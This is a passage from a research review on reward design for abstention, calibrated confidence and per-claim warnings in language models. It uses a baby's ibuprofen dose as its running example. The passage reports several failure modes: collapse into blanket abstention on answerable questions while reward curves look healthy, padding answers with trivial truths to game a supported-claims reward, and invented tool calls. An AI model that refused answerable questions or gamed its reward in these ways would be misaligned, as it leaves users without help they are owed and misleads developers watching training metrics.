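| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | Wrong | −0.88 | −7.88 | −2.65 |
| 8 abstentions | Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so groups like the first one are common. Training on them makes abstention more likely, even on questions the model could have answered, because all questions share the same weights. Eventually the model abstains all eight times. The rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero, so the model has no signal to learn from, even if it could have answered correctly.

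Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. They sorted the groups of responses that two models produced early in training. Most of the groups from which a model can learn about abstention contained only errors and abstentions. With a penalty of 1 and 64 questions per training step, Llama 3.1 8B quickly began abstaining on every question.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem by cancelling the penalty. In the table, a lone wrong answer at λ = 9 has an advantage nine times as large as that of a lone correct answer, as intended, but division makes the two equal in size. A model that rarely answers therefore trains as if λ were 1, with a threshold of 50% whatever penalty the developer chose. Division also makes a very small penalty larger. Yang and colleagues tried λ = 0.1, at which a model should answer whenever it has a 9% chance of being right. With division, the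 model was abstaining on 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Reinforced Hesitation uses a variant of GRPO without the division, which may be one reason its penalties produced such clearly different models.

### The collapse law

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that collapse can also happen without the division. The reward changes the model's tendency to answer at a rate proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the model's probability of answering a question. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so a model that has almost stopped answering is very slow to learn to answer again.

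Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point and should pull it back toward answering. But Che and colleagues show that the factor a(1 − a) multiplies this pull as well as the reward signal, so the two weaken together.

The theory requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share the parameters that control willingness to answer, and abstention must be an action that the model chooses during training. Suppose that λ = 9 and a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. It earns an average of 0.5 points per question on the easy half and −7.0 on the hard half, so answering everything earns an average of −3.25. Abstaining on everything earns 0. The best policy, answering only the easy half, earns an average of 0.25 across all questions.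 Training can gain 3.25 points by making the model less willing to answer anything, and only another 0.25 by teaching it to tell the two halves apart.

The average reward approaches zero from below, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who looks only at the reward curve will see steady improvement while the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had kept the ability to answer but was abstaining. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed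 at 1.000. This is good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model abstain on questions it could answer.

A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. It abstained for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, after most developers would have stopped the run.

Reinforced Hesitation shows that collapse is not inevitable when answering everything loses points. The medical model trained without a penalty was right about half the time, so answering everything at λ = 2 would have lost points. The model trained at λ = 2 still answered 21% of the questions, 76% of them correctly. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80, but only 10% by step 300. Che and colleagues also built their training mixture to meet their conditions, and the first token their model produced determined whether it abstained.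 They did not test freely worded refusals.

Abstaining on almost every question can even be correct. The medical model trained at λ = 10 abstained on more than 99% of questions. Its threshold for answering was 91%, and none of the medical models got more than 87% of its answers right, so there may have been almost no questions it should have answered. Forcing such a model to answer, as Che and colleagues did, distinguishes this case from a collapse.

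### A reward of 0.05 for search agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found an extreme example in search agents, models that search several times before replying. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a fixed reward r for abstaining. With r = 0.05, answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being right. Yet the agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions. An agent trained the same way but with no reward for abstaining answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

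GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributed. If six replies are wrong and two are abstentions, the abstentions' advantage after division is +1.73 whether the abstention reward r is 0.05 or 0.9. Lowering r reduces this advantage only in groups that contain a correct answer, and an untrained agent produces few such groups. Abstaining is also much easier to learn than a multi-step search.

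Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. With a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, the model abstained 23.9% of the time. Compared with training without the reward, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%, but the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 64.9%.

Their remedy, AWA-RL, gives each question its own abstention reward. They first train an agent without abstention and measure its success rate p on each question, counting anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

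1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Without extra courage (γ = 1), abstaining on a question with a 30% success rate earns 0.70. At γ = 0.2 it earns only 0.21, which encourages the agent to keep searching. A second adjustment compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the share that these success rates imply. If the agent abstains too often, the reward falls, to as low as −1. If it abstains too rarely, the reward rises.

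At γ = 0.2, the agent trained from scratch no longer collapsed. It abstained on 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. The agent that started from example searches reached 52.9% accuracy, with 66.2% of its answers correct. Both figures were higher than with the fixed reward of 0.2. The method requires an additional training run and a pass over all the training questions.

This caution may depend on the setting. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent, with its own prompt, on their questions whose evidence had been deleted, and it never abstained. Differences between the two search systems could explain part of this, but an agent trained to abstain should have done so on at least some of the questions.

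### Rewards that follow the model's success rate

AWA-RL measures what the model can answer before training starts. KARL and TIAR update that estimate during training, using the other replies in the group.

The KARL reward depends on whether any reply in the group is correct. If one is, a correct answer earns 1 point, and errors and abstentions both lose 1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 point and an error loses 1. To keep the model out of the abstention trap, Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the KARL reward and half use the plain right-or-wrong reward, under which groups without a correct answer have no effect. The second stage uses only the KARL reward. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never relearned to abstain, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

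The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, tested on the same kind of questions as in training.

| Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right or wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way, λ = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL's model gives more correct answers than the model trained with the three-way reward, but also more wrong ones. If abstaining scores zero, KARL's model does best when the penalty for an error is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. The right-or-wrong model is better at smaller penalties, and the three-way model is better at larger ones.

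Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and writes eight replies. At least one will be correct 57% of the time, and KARL then punishes abstention as severely as an error. That is reasonable for trivia, where the aim is to draw out whatever the model knows, but teaching a model to guess at doses would be dangerous.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, the share p̂ of attempted answers that are correct. It keeps the three-way reward with λ = 1, calculates the advantages as usual, and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. This raises the advantage by 0.67 if one of six attempts is correct and lowers it by 0.67 if five are.

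Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining on a hard question raises the group's average reward, which lowers the advantage of a rare correct answer. When they tried changing the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

TIAR does not address the trap. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, p̂ is 0, so abstentions get the largest possible bonus in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. When a group contains only abstentions, p̂ is undefined and TIAR makes no adjustment. Training with TIAR did not collapse in the published experiments, perhaps because λ was 1 and training lasted only 20 steps.

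TIAR's gains are also small. On *AbstentionBench*, it beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues also report only one training run.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can avoid collapse into silence by not letting the model abstain during training. The model answers every question and states how confident it is, and software applies a threshold only when the finished model is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way with a method called RLCR. If the stated confidence is q, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

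y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier score, a penalty for the squared distance between the confidence and the outcome. To see why honesty is the best policy, suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If the model states 0.9, it loses 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it states 0.5, it also loses 0.25. If it states 0.7, it loses 0.21. For any p, the average Brier penalty is

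p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

Under the Brier score alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding the point for correctness fixes this. When the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct earns the highest expected reward.

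Some other proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, fail here. With that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues show that the combination works when the scoring rule is bounded, meaning that its penalties have a limit.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, and they sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

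| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, while RLCR cut calibration error there roughly in half compared with the untrained model. The pattern was similar after training on mathematics, where the error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.25 for RLCR and 0.49 for ordinary training. The reward mattered more than the instructions, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error on unfamiliar tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39.

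Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an average gap of 21 points is still too large for high-stakes uses. If a model states 95% confidence in a dose but has a 74% chance of being right, the software would let the answer through at L = 19, even though its expected score is 0.74 − 0.26 × 19 = −4.2.

Che and colleagues propose nearly the same reward to fix collapse, but give correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of answering correctly, and this is almost flat near zero. Raising that chance from 5% to 10% on a hard question increases the expected reward by less than 0.01. If correctness counts double, the same improvement increases it by almost 0.06. In their experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read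 the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so their results don't show that the model would state it in words.

Training directly on a high penalty, when it does not collapse, can be more effective than confidence training. Mohamadi and colleagues applied thresholds to an RLCR model on MATH. At λ = 1 it did almost as well as the model trained for that penalty. At λ = 10, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 91%, the two made about equally many errors (2.6% and 2.8%), but the RLCR model gave only 42.7% correct answers, compared with 62.9%. Its confidence did not separate right from wrong answers well enough near the top of the scale. RLCR's advantage is that the developer can change the threshold without training the model again.

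### Stakes and evidence in the reward

All of these rewards depend on whether the answer was correct. Few include the other two conditions for a verification warning.

| Method | What the reward uses besides correctness | Stakes | Access to a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Hesitation | A penalty fixed for each model | One level for all questions | No |
| AWA-RL | Earlier success rate, share of abstentions in the batch | No | Only through success rates measured with search |
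| KARL | Whether any reply in the group is correct | No | No |
| TIAR | Share of attempts that are correct | No | No |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | Left to the threshold in use | No |
| EchoSpec | A fixed penalty of 0.1, whether the agent found the evidence | One level for all questions | Yes |

None of these methods penalizes a question about a baby's dose differently from a quiz question within the same training run. A developer could do this by setting λ to the cost of each question, as assigned by Lei and colleagues. With RLCR, the software could instead apply a confidence threshold of 0.95 to the parent's question and 0.5 to the quiz question, but this would still require a way to tell the two apart.

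Giving a model tools can make it less willing to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training that rewarded only correct answers made models invent tools more often.

EchoSpec is the only one of these methods that rewards the agent for retrieving the evidence. A correct answer earns 1 point if the agent retrieved the passage that settles the question, and 0.25 otherwise. When the researchers have deleted the evidence, the agent earns 1 point for abstaining. It also gets a bonus for finding relevant passages, whatever it replies, so the bonus doesn't favor answering over abstaining.

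The trained agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence, compared with 1.4% for an agent trained on exact matches. But it also abstained on 27.8% of the same questions when the evidence was available, so it distinguished the two situations only slightly. Giving the full point for correct answers without evidence made no clear difference to abstention, while removing the penalty for errors lowered it to 20.6%, so the penalty apparently increased abstention more than the reward for evidence did.

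These rewards also have no separate score for a correct dose given with a request to check the leaflet. A developer could score such requests as in the four-action example, but the program would then have to judge whether the request refers to the right claim, which is harder than comparing a short answer with an answer key.

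## Marking doubtful claims in long answers

Most of the training methods above treat a reply as one answer that is right, wrong or missing. But a reply to a worried parent contains many claims, and usually only one or two of them need a warning. To place the warnings, a chatbot or the software around it has to split the reply into individual claims, leaving out anything that cannot be true or false. It then has to estimate how doubtful each claim is and decide whether to keep, soften, flag or delete it.

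Suppose the reply about ibuprofen reads: "It's horrible to see a baby with a fever. Ibuprofen relieves pain and lowers fever, and it has been on sale in Britain since 1969. At five months and 7 kg, the dose is 2.5 ml up to three times in 24 hours. This is the current guideline."

### Splitting the reply into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which uses a language model to extract claims for fact-checking. It handles one sentence at a time, with the surrounding text as context. A selection stage removes unverifiable content, such as the remark that a baby's fever is horrible to see. A disambiguation stage looks for ambiguous wording and tries to resolve it from the context. A decomposition stage then writes out claims that make sense on their own, with inferred words in brackets: "The dose [of ibuprofen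 for a five-month-old baby who weighs 7 kg] is 2.5 ml."

Without the bracketed words, a fact-checker could compare the 2.5 ml claim with the instructions for a ten-year-old and wrongly judge it false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, then look for evidence on both versions. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York contains a claim about each state, but also the claim that California exists. Because splitting has no natural stopping point, they don't grade a method on how finely it splits sentences.

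Claimify drops a sentence when the context doesn't settle what it means. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the underlying model. It could easily happen to "This is the current guideline", because the parent never mentioned a country. Skipping such a sentence matters little to a fact-checker, but the parent needs a warning mainly because the country and the strength of the liquid are unknown. A chatbot should therefore flag this kind of ambiguity or ask about it.

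Even people need practice to agree on what counts as a factual claim. When three annotators labeled sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements.

Small classifiers can do the sorting with little compute, but they may learn the style of their training data. Bell (2025), in *Less Can be More*, trained one on political speeches and published fact-checks. It classified 91.7% of new sentences from those sources correctly, but only 63.3% of tweets. Because 63.0% of the tweets contained claims, labeling every tweet a claim would have been about as accurate, and the classifier labeled nearly all of them that way.

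### Choosing which claims deserve attention

Professional fact-checkers cannot check everything, so they have to decide which claims are worth the time. Software built to help them often tests only whether a claim can be checked. One prompt that Bell tested, from a system called Factcheck-GPT, defines a "checkworthy" text as a factual statement rather than an opinion or a question, though one of its own examples marks the opinion "Friends is a great TV series" as worth checking. Claimify also looks only for verifiable content and does not rank claims by importance. A system that uses this standard would treat the year ibuprofen went on sale and its dose as equally worth checking.

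A warning system also needs an estimate of each claim's stakes. In the four-action example, a warning was worthwhile when the expected harm, (1 − p)L, exceeded 0.3, the burden of the reader's check. The table applies that rule to the reply, using invented values.

| Claim | Chance of being right (p) | Harm if wrong (L) | Expected harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain and lowers fever | 0.999 | 19 | 0.02 | Keep |
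| It has been on sale in Britain since 1969 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | Soften to "since the 1960s" |
| The dose is 2.5 ml up to three times in 24 hours | 0.90 | 19 | 1.90 | Keep, with a warning |
| This is the current guideline | 0.70 | 19 | 5.70 | Delete |

The date doesn't matter enough to need a warning, but vaguer wording makes it less likely to be wrong and gives the reader nothing extra to do. The parent loses no advice when the last sentence is deleted, because it only made the dose sound more authoritative than the model could justify. In the warning on the dose, the model can instead say that it hasn't looked up the current guidance.

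### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

The best-studied of these actions is deletion, because it can come with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, extended conformal methods from whole answers to the claims inside them. The developer chooses an error rate α, and with a probability of at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new answer is correct. The procedure has five steps:

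1. Have the model answer n calibration questions, and split the answers into claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other answers to the same question.
3. Have people label each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which no false claim survives.
5. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for all new answers.

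With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. If the new question resembles the old ones, this threshold has a 41/51 chance, or just over 80%, of being high enough, by the same counting argument as for conformal abstention.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but filtering with a poor score removes many true claims. Suppose the fever claim appears in all five of the other answers, a false claim about the guideline in four, and the correct dose in three. A threshold that removes the guideline claim also removes the dose, so removing an error that the model repeats consistently means losing true claims that it repeats less often.

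Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three collections. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For questions typed into a search engine, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and for math problems, removing about a tenth raised it by a similar amount. When they calibrated on a random half of the prompts and tested on the other half, the measured share varied from split to split with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a developer with so few examples could easily miss the target.

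As with conformal abstention, the guarantee holds only on average over all questions. However, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

Another weakness is that an empty answer counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often anything was left after filtering and whether it still answered the question. At high factuality targets, many answers became empty or useless, even though the models had a reference text with enough information to answer, which a chatbot without search would lack.

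Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee could fail when new answers differed from the calibration answers. With a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims, answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell short of the target, most clearly in mathematics. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Putting enough false claims into the calibration set restored the target but left many more answers empty. The researchers also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored the claims at least as well as much larger language models.

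### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims one by one can break an argument. A chatbot might write that the dose is 7.5 mg per kilogram, that a 7 kg baby therefore needs 52.5 mg, and that this is about 2.6 ml of a liquid that contains 100 mg per 5 ml. If the software deletes the strength of the liquid and keeps the volume, the remaining text is more dangerous than the original.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters an answer so that earlier statements support each claim that remains. The method uses a graph that links every claim to those it depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the method assumes a correct graph, which may not be available in practice.

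A more recent method chooses among whole answers and never edits them. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 20 answers to each question. GPT-4o scored each claim on the assumption that the claims before it were correct, and the product of these scores was the answer's score. The method picks at random among the answers that score above a calibrated threshold, and it is more likely to abstain when fewer answers pass. Ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so a long answer needs very reliable claims to pass.

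On competition math problems, deleting doubtful claims left many solutions incomplete once the target for correctness reached 60%. The new method abstained on some problems but gave more complete solutions overall at high targets. On biographies, which method did better depended on how abstentions were valued. The language model judge preferred a heavily edited biography to none, so deletion scored higher on average. That preference may suit a reader who is curious about a politician, but a parent looking up a medicine dose is better off with no answer than with one that gives the volume and omits the concentration.

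### Making a claim less specific

Softening keeps part of a doubtful claim. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) cites Google's chatbot Bard, which said in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the statement would have been true and still informative.

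In this method, the model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions, and the last option is to omit the claim. For example, "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897". The software selects the most specific version that meets the threshold, and the model combines the selected claims into a new text.

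To measure how much information this loses, Goren and colleagues count how many things a claim could describe. If N people are in a database and n of them fit the claim, its information is

I = 1 − log n / log N.

The Wikidata database lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a measure of information based on these counts, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim would keep none.

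Across five models, softening doubtful claims instead of deleting them reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. For GPT-5.2 on biographies, the reduction was 36%. Coverage is the share of information that remains, so a smaller area means the softened answers were more accurate for the same amount of detail.

Making doubtful claims vaguer (*selective abstraction*) works well for dates and places, which are often still useful when less specific. It doesn't work for the baby's dose, because "a few milliliters" would leave the parent guessing. Goren and colleagues, who named the method, also caution that a softened claim is still unverified, and they recommend source checks and human review when the stakes are high. The method can therefore reduce the number of warnings in a reply, but the dose still needs one.

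### Training on whole answers

All of these methods edit or select answers after the model has written them. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to write more reliable answers. For each training prompt, they saved up to ten relevant web pages. A second model compared every new answer with passages from these pages, and the answer earned 1 point if it did not contradict them and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

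The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the general quality of replies.

| Version | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
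| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly stopped making incorrect claims. It also abstained more on the short questions, which allowed "I don't know" as an answer. On PopQA, it declined 55.2% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

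Rewarding the share of supported claims made replies worse because a model can raise that share by padding. If eight of ten claims are correct, adding ten trivial truths raises the share from 80% to 90%. Padding never helps under the binary reward, because an answer earns the point only if every claim passes. An additional claim with a 90% chance of being right multiplies the expected reward by 0.9.

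By the same logic, the safest answer makes no claims. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer, so in Chow's terms the threshold for answering is 100%. The model keeps answering mainly because a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from its original behavior. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies, and tripling the penalty solved the problem.

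The reward does not depend on the stakes, since a wrong year and a wrong dose both get 0. It also penalizes only contradictions. A claim such as "This is the current guideline" gets the full point if no saved page contradicts it, even if none supports it. The training therefore teaches a model to leave out claims that are probably false, but not to tell the reader which of the remaining claims it could not check.

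Linguistic calibration, introduced by Band, Li and colleagues in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), keeps doubtful claims in the text and trains the model to express the doubt. A second language model, simulating a reader, reads the text and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. If the text gives a 70% chance that the dose is 2.5 ml, the reader should assign 0.7 to that dose. The closer these forecasts are to the truth, the higher the writing model's reward. As with RLCR, honest probabilities get the highest reward on average, but here the reward depends on how useful the whole text is to someone making a decision.

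This reward fits verification warnings better than the binary one because it trains the model to keep an uncertain dose and include how uncertain it is. But it works only if people interpret the model's phrases as the simulated reader does.

### Whether the words match the doubt

Without such training, models usually express doubt with phrases such as "probably" or "I think". A reader could learn how a model uses these phrases, even if it uses them differently from people, as long as it uses them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

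A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by sampling more answers to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict it. The average of these estimates over all sentences containing "probably" is the confidence that the word expresses in that model's answers. If "probably" averages 80% on one set of questions, it should also average about 80% on another.

The table shows five of the models. The error columns give the average gap between a marker's confidence on one sample of questions and the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The last two columns show how closely the ranking of markers, from least to most confident, matched between sets of questions. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

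| Model | Error, same set | Error, other sets | Order, with unmarked sentences | Order, markers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, the error roughly doubled on a different set of questions. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its markers all stood for nearly the same confidence, so little could change and a reader could not have learned much from which marker it used.

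In four of the five models, much of the apparent stability in the order of the markers came from sentences with no marker. Whether a model hedges is therefore a more dependable signal than which hedge it uses. For warnings, this favors either flagging a claim or leaving it unmarked, rather than grading it on a scale from "possibly" to "almost certainly".

Consistent wording would still not guarantee correct claims, because this measure of confidence, like semantic entropy, misses errors that a model repeats every time. The phrase "I haven't been able to look this up" has an advantage here because it describes the session and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Software can check it against the record of tool calls, which isn't possible for a word like "probably".

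### What readers do with the signals

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of how people respond. It combined interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, and an experiment with 5,151 more.

People interviewed about chatbots wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure like 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A parent who reads "85% confident" as "85% verified" may not check the answer against the leaflet.

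In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. Almost 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, usually by searching online or reading the sources. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common methods. These self-reports don't show how often people check a particular dose. That rate helps determine whether answering with a warning is better than not answering.

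In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a physics problem, snake plant care, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The reply was wrong in half of the conditions. The wrong labetalol reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some replies had no indicator, and others came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

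On a five-point scale, participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of correct replies at 3.77 and wrong replies at 3.62. Replies marked as high and low confidence received the same two ratings, respectively, so the indicator affected participants' ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and neither had much effect. Participants trusted replies slightly more with plain confidence labels or source icons than with percentages. They trusted medical replies least, regardless of the indicator.

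Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the reply was correct. The type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference to trust, while correctness made a very large one. But a warning needs to work before the reader learns whether the reply is correct. A parent, for example, normally gives the medicine before learning whether the dose was right. The small effect on first impressions is therefore the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent harm with a label.

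But the experiment measured opinions of the chatbot and did not record whether people looked anything up, so it is not a direct test of verification warnings. Every medical reply, with or without an indicator, also ended with advice to consult a professional, which may have weakened the contrast between the two. Most of the indicators applied to the whole reply, whereas one interviewee suggested bolding the doubtful parts and asking readers to check those.

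An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit from doubt written into the reply. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker and statistically insignificant effect. Warren and colleagues also stress that people's reactions to such statements depend heavily on the phrasing.

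### Frequent and rare warnings

Critics of warnings argue that people stop reading them once they appear everywhere. Ignoring blanket medical disclaimers would be sensible, since they are the same for right and wrong answers. If 10 of 100 claims are wrong and all 100 carry a warning, a flagged claim still has only a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reader has 100 claims to check.

A selective system could do much better. If it flags 8 of the 10 wrong claims and 9 of the 90 correct ones, the reader has 17 claims to check, and almost half of them are wrong. This is the argument for making warnings rare and specific, and it doesn't depend on readers becoming more patient.

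The benefit depends on how well the system finds errors. In this example, 2 of the 83 unflagged claims are wrong. If the system catches only 4 of the 10 errors, 6 of the 87 unflagged claims are wrong, or about 7%. Readers may then be worse off than with no warnings, because they could assume the chatbot has checked the unflagged claims. One of Warren and colleagues' participants interpreted high confidence in a similar way. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but made people reject more correct ones.

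The arithmetic is a reason to keep warnings rare, but it doesn't prove that people will act on them. Each participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw only one reply, so nobody had time to tire of warnings. A better test would show each participant dozens of replies over several weeks, with frequent warnings for some participants and rare ones for others, and record which claims they looked up.

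## Tests on unseen domains

Developers cannot write training examples for every subject users raise. A chatbot trained to put warnings on medicine doses will also get questions about wiring, tax deadlines and brake fluid. If it has learned to recognize claims that need checking in general, it should warn users about those claims in the new subjects too, and leave out unnecessary warnings. Researchers call it transfer when behavior learned from one kind of data carries over to another.

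### What can be new about a domain

Studies use "unseen" and "out-of-domain" for several kinds of change. The smallest is a new dataset that covers similar material. VeriFY, trained on trivia, still reduced errors on questions that people had typed into a search engine. But Moon's threshold, calibrated on TriviaQA, let through too many wrong answers on PopQA.

Switching to a new subject, such as from medicine to electrical work, is a larger change. RLCR roughly halved calibration error on tasks not seen in training, but the remaining error was large.

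An unseen domain can also bring a new reason for doubt. For example, a model trained to recognize questions that nobody can answer may be given questions that rest on a false assumption. Wagner's answerability probe lost much of its accuracy when he moved it from SelfAware to the Reddit questions in CREPE.

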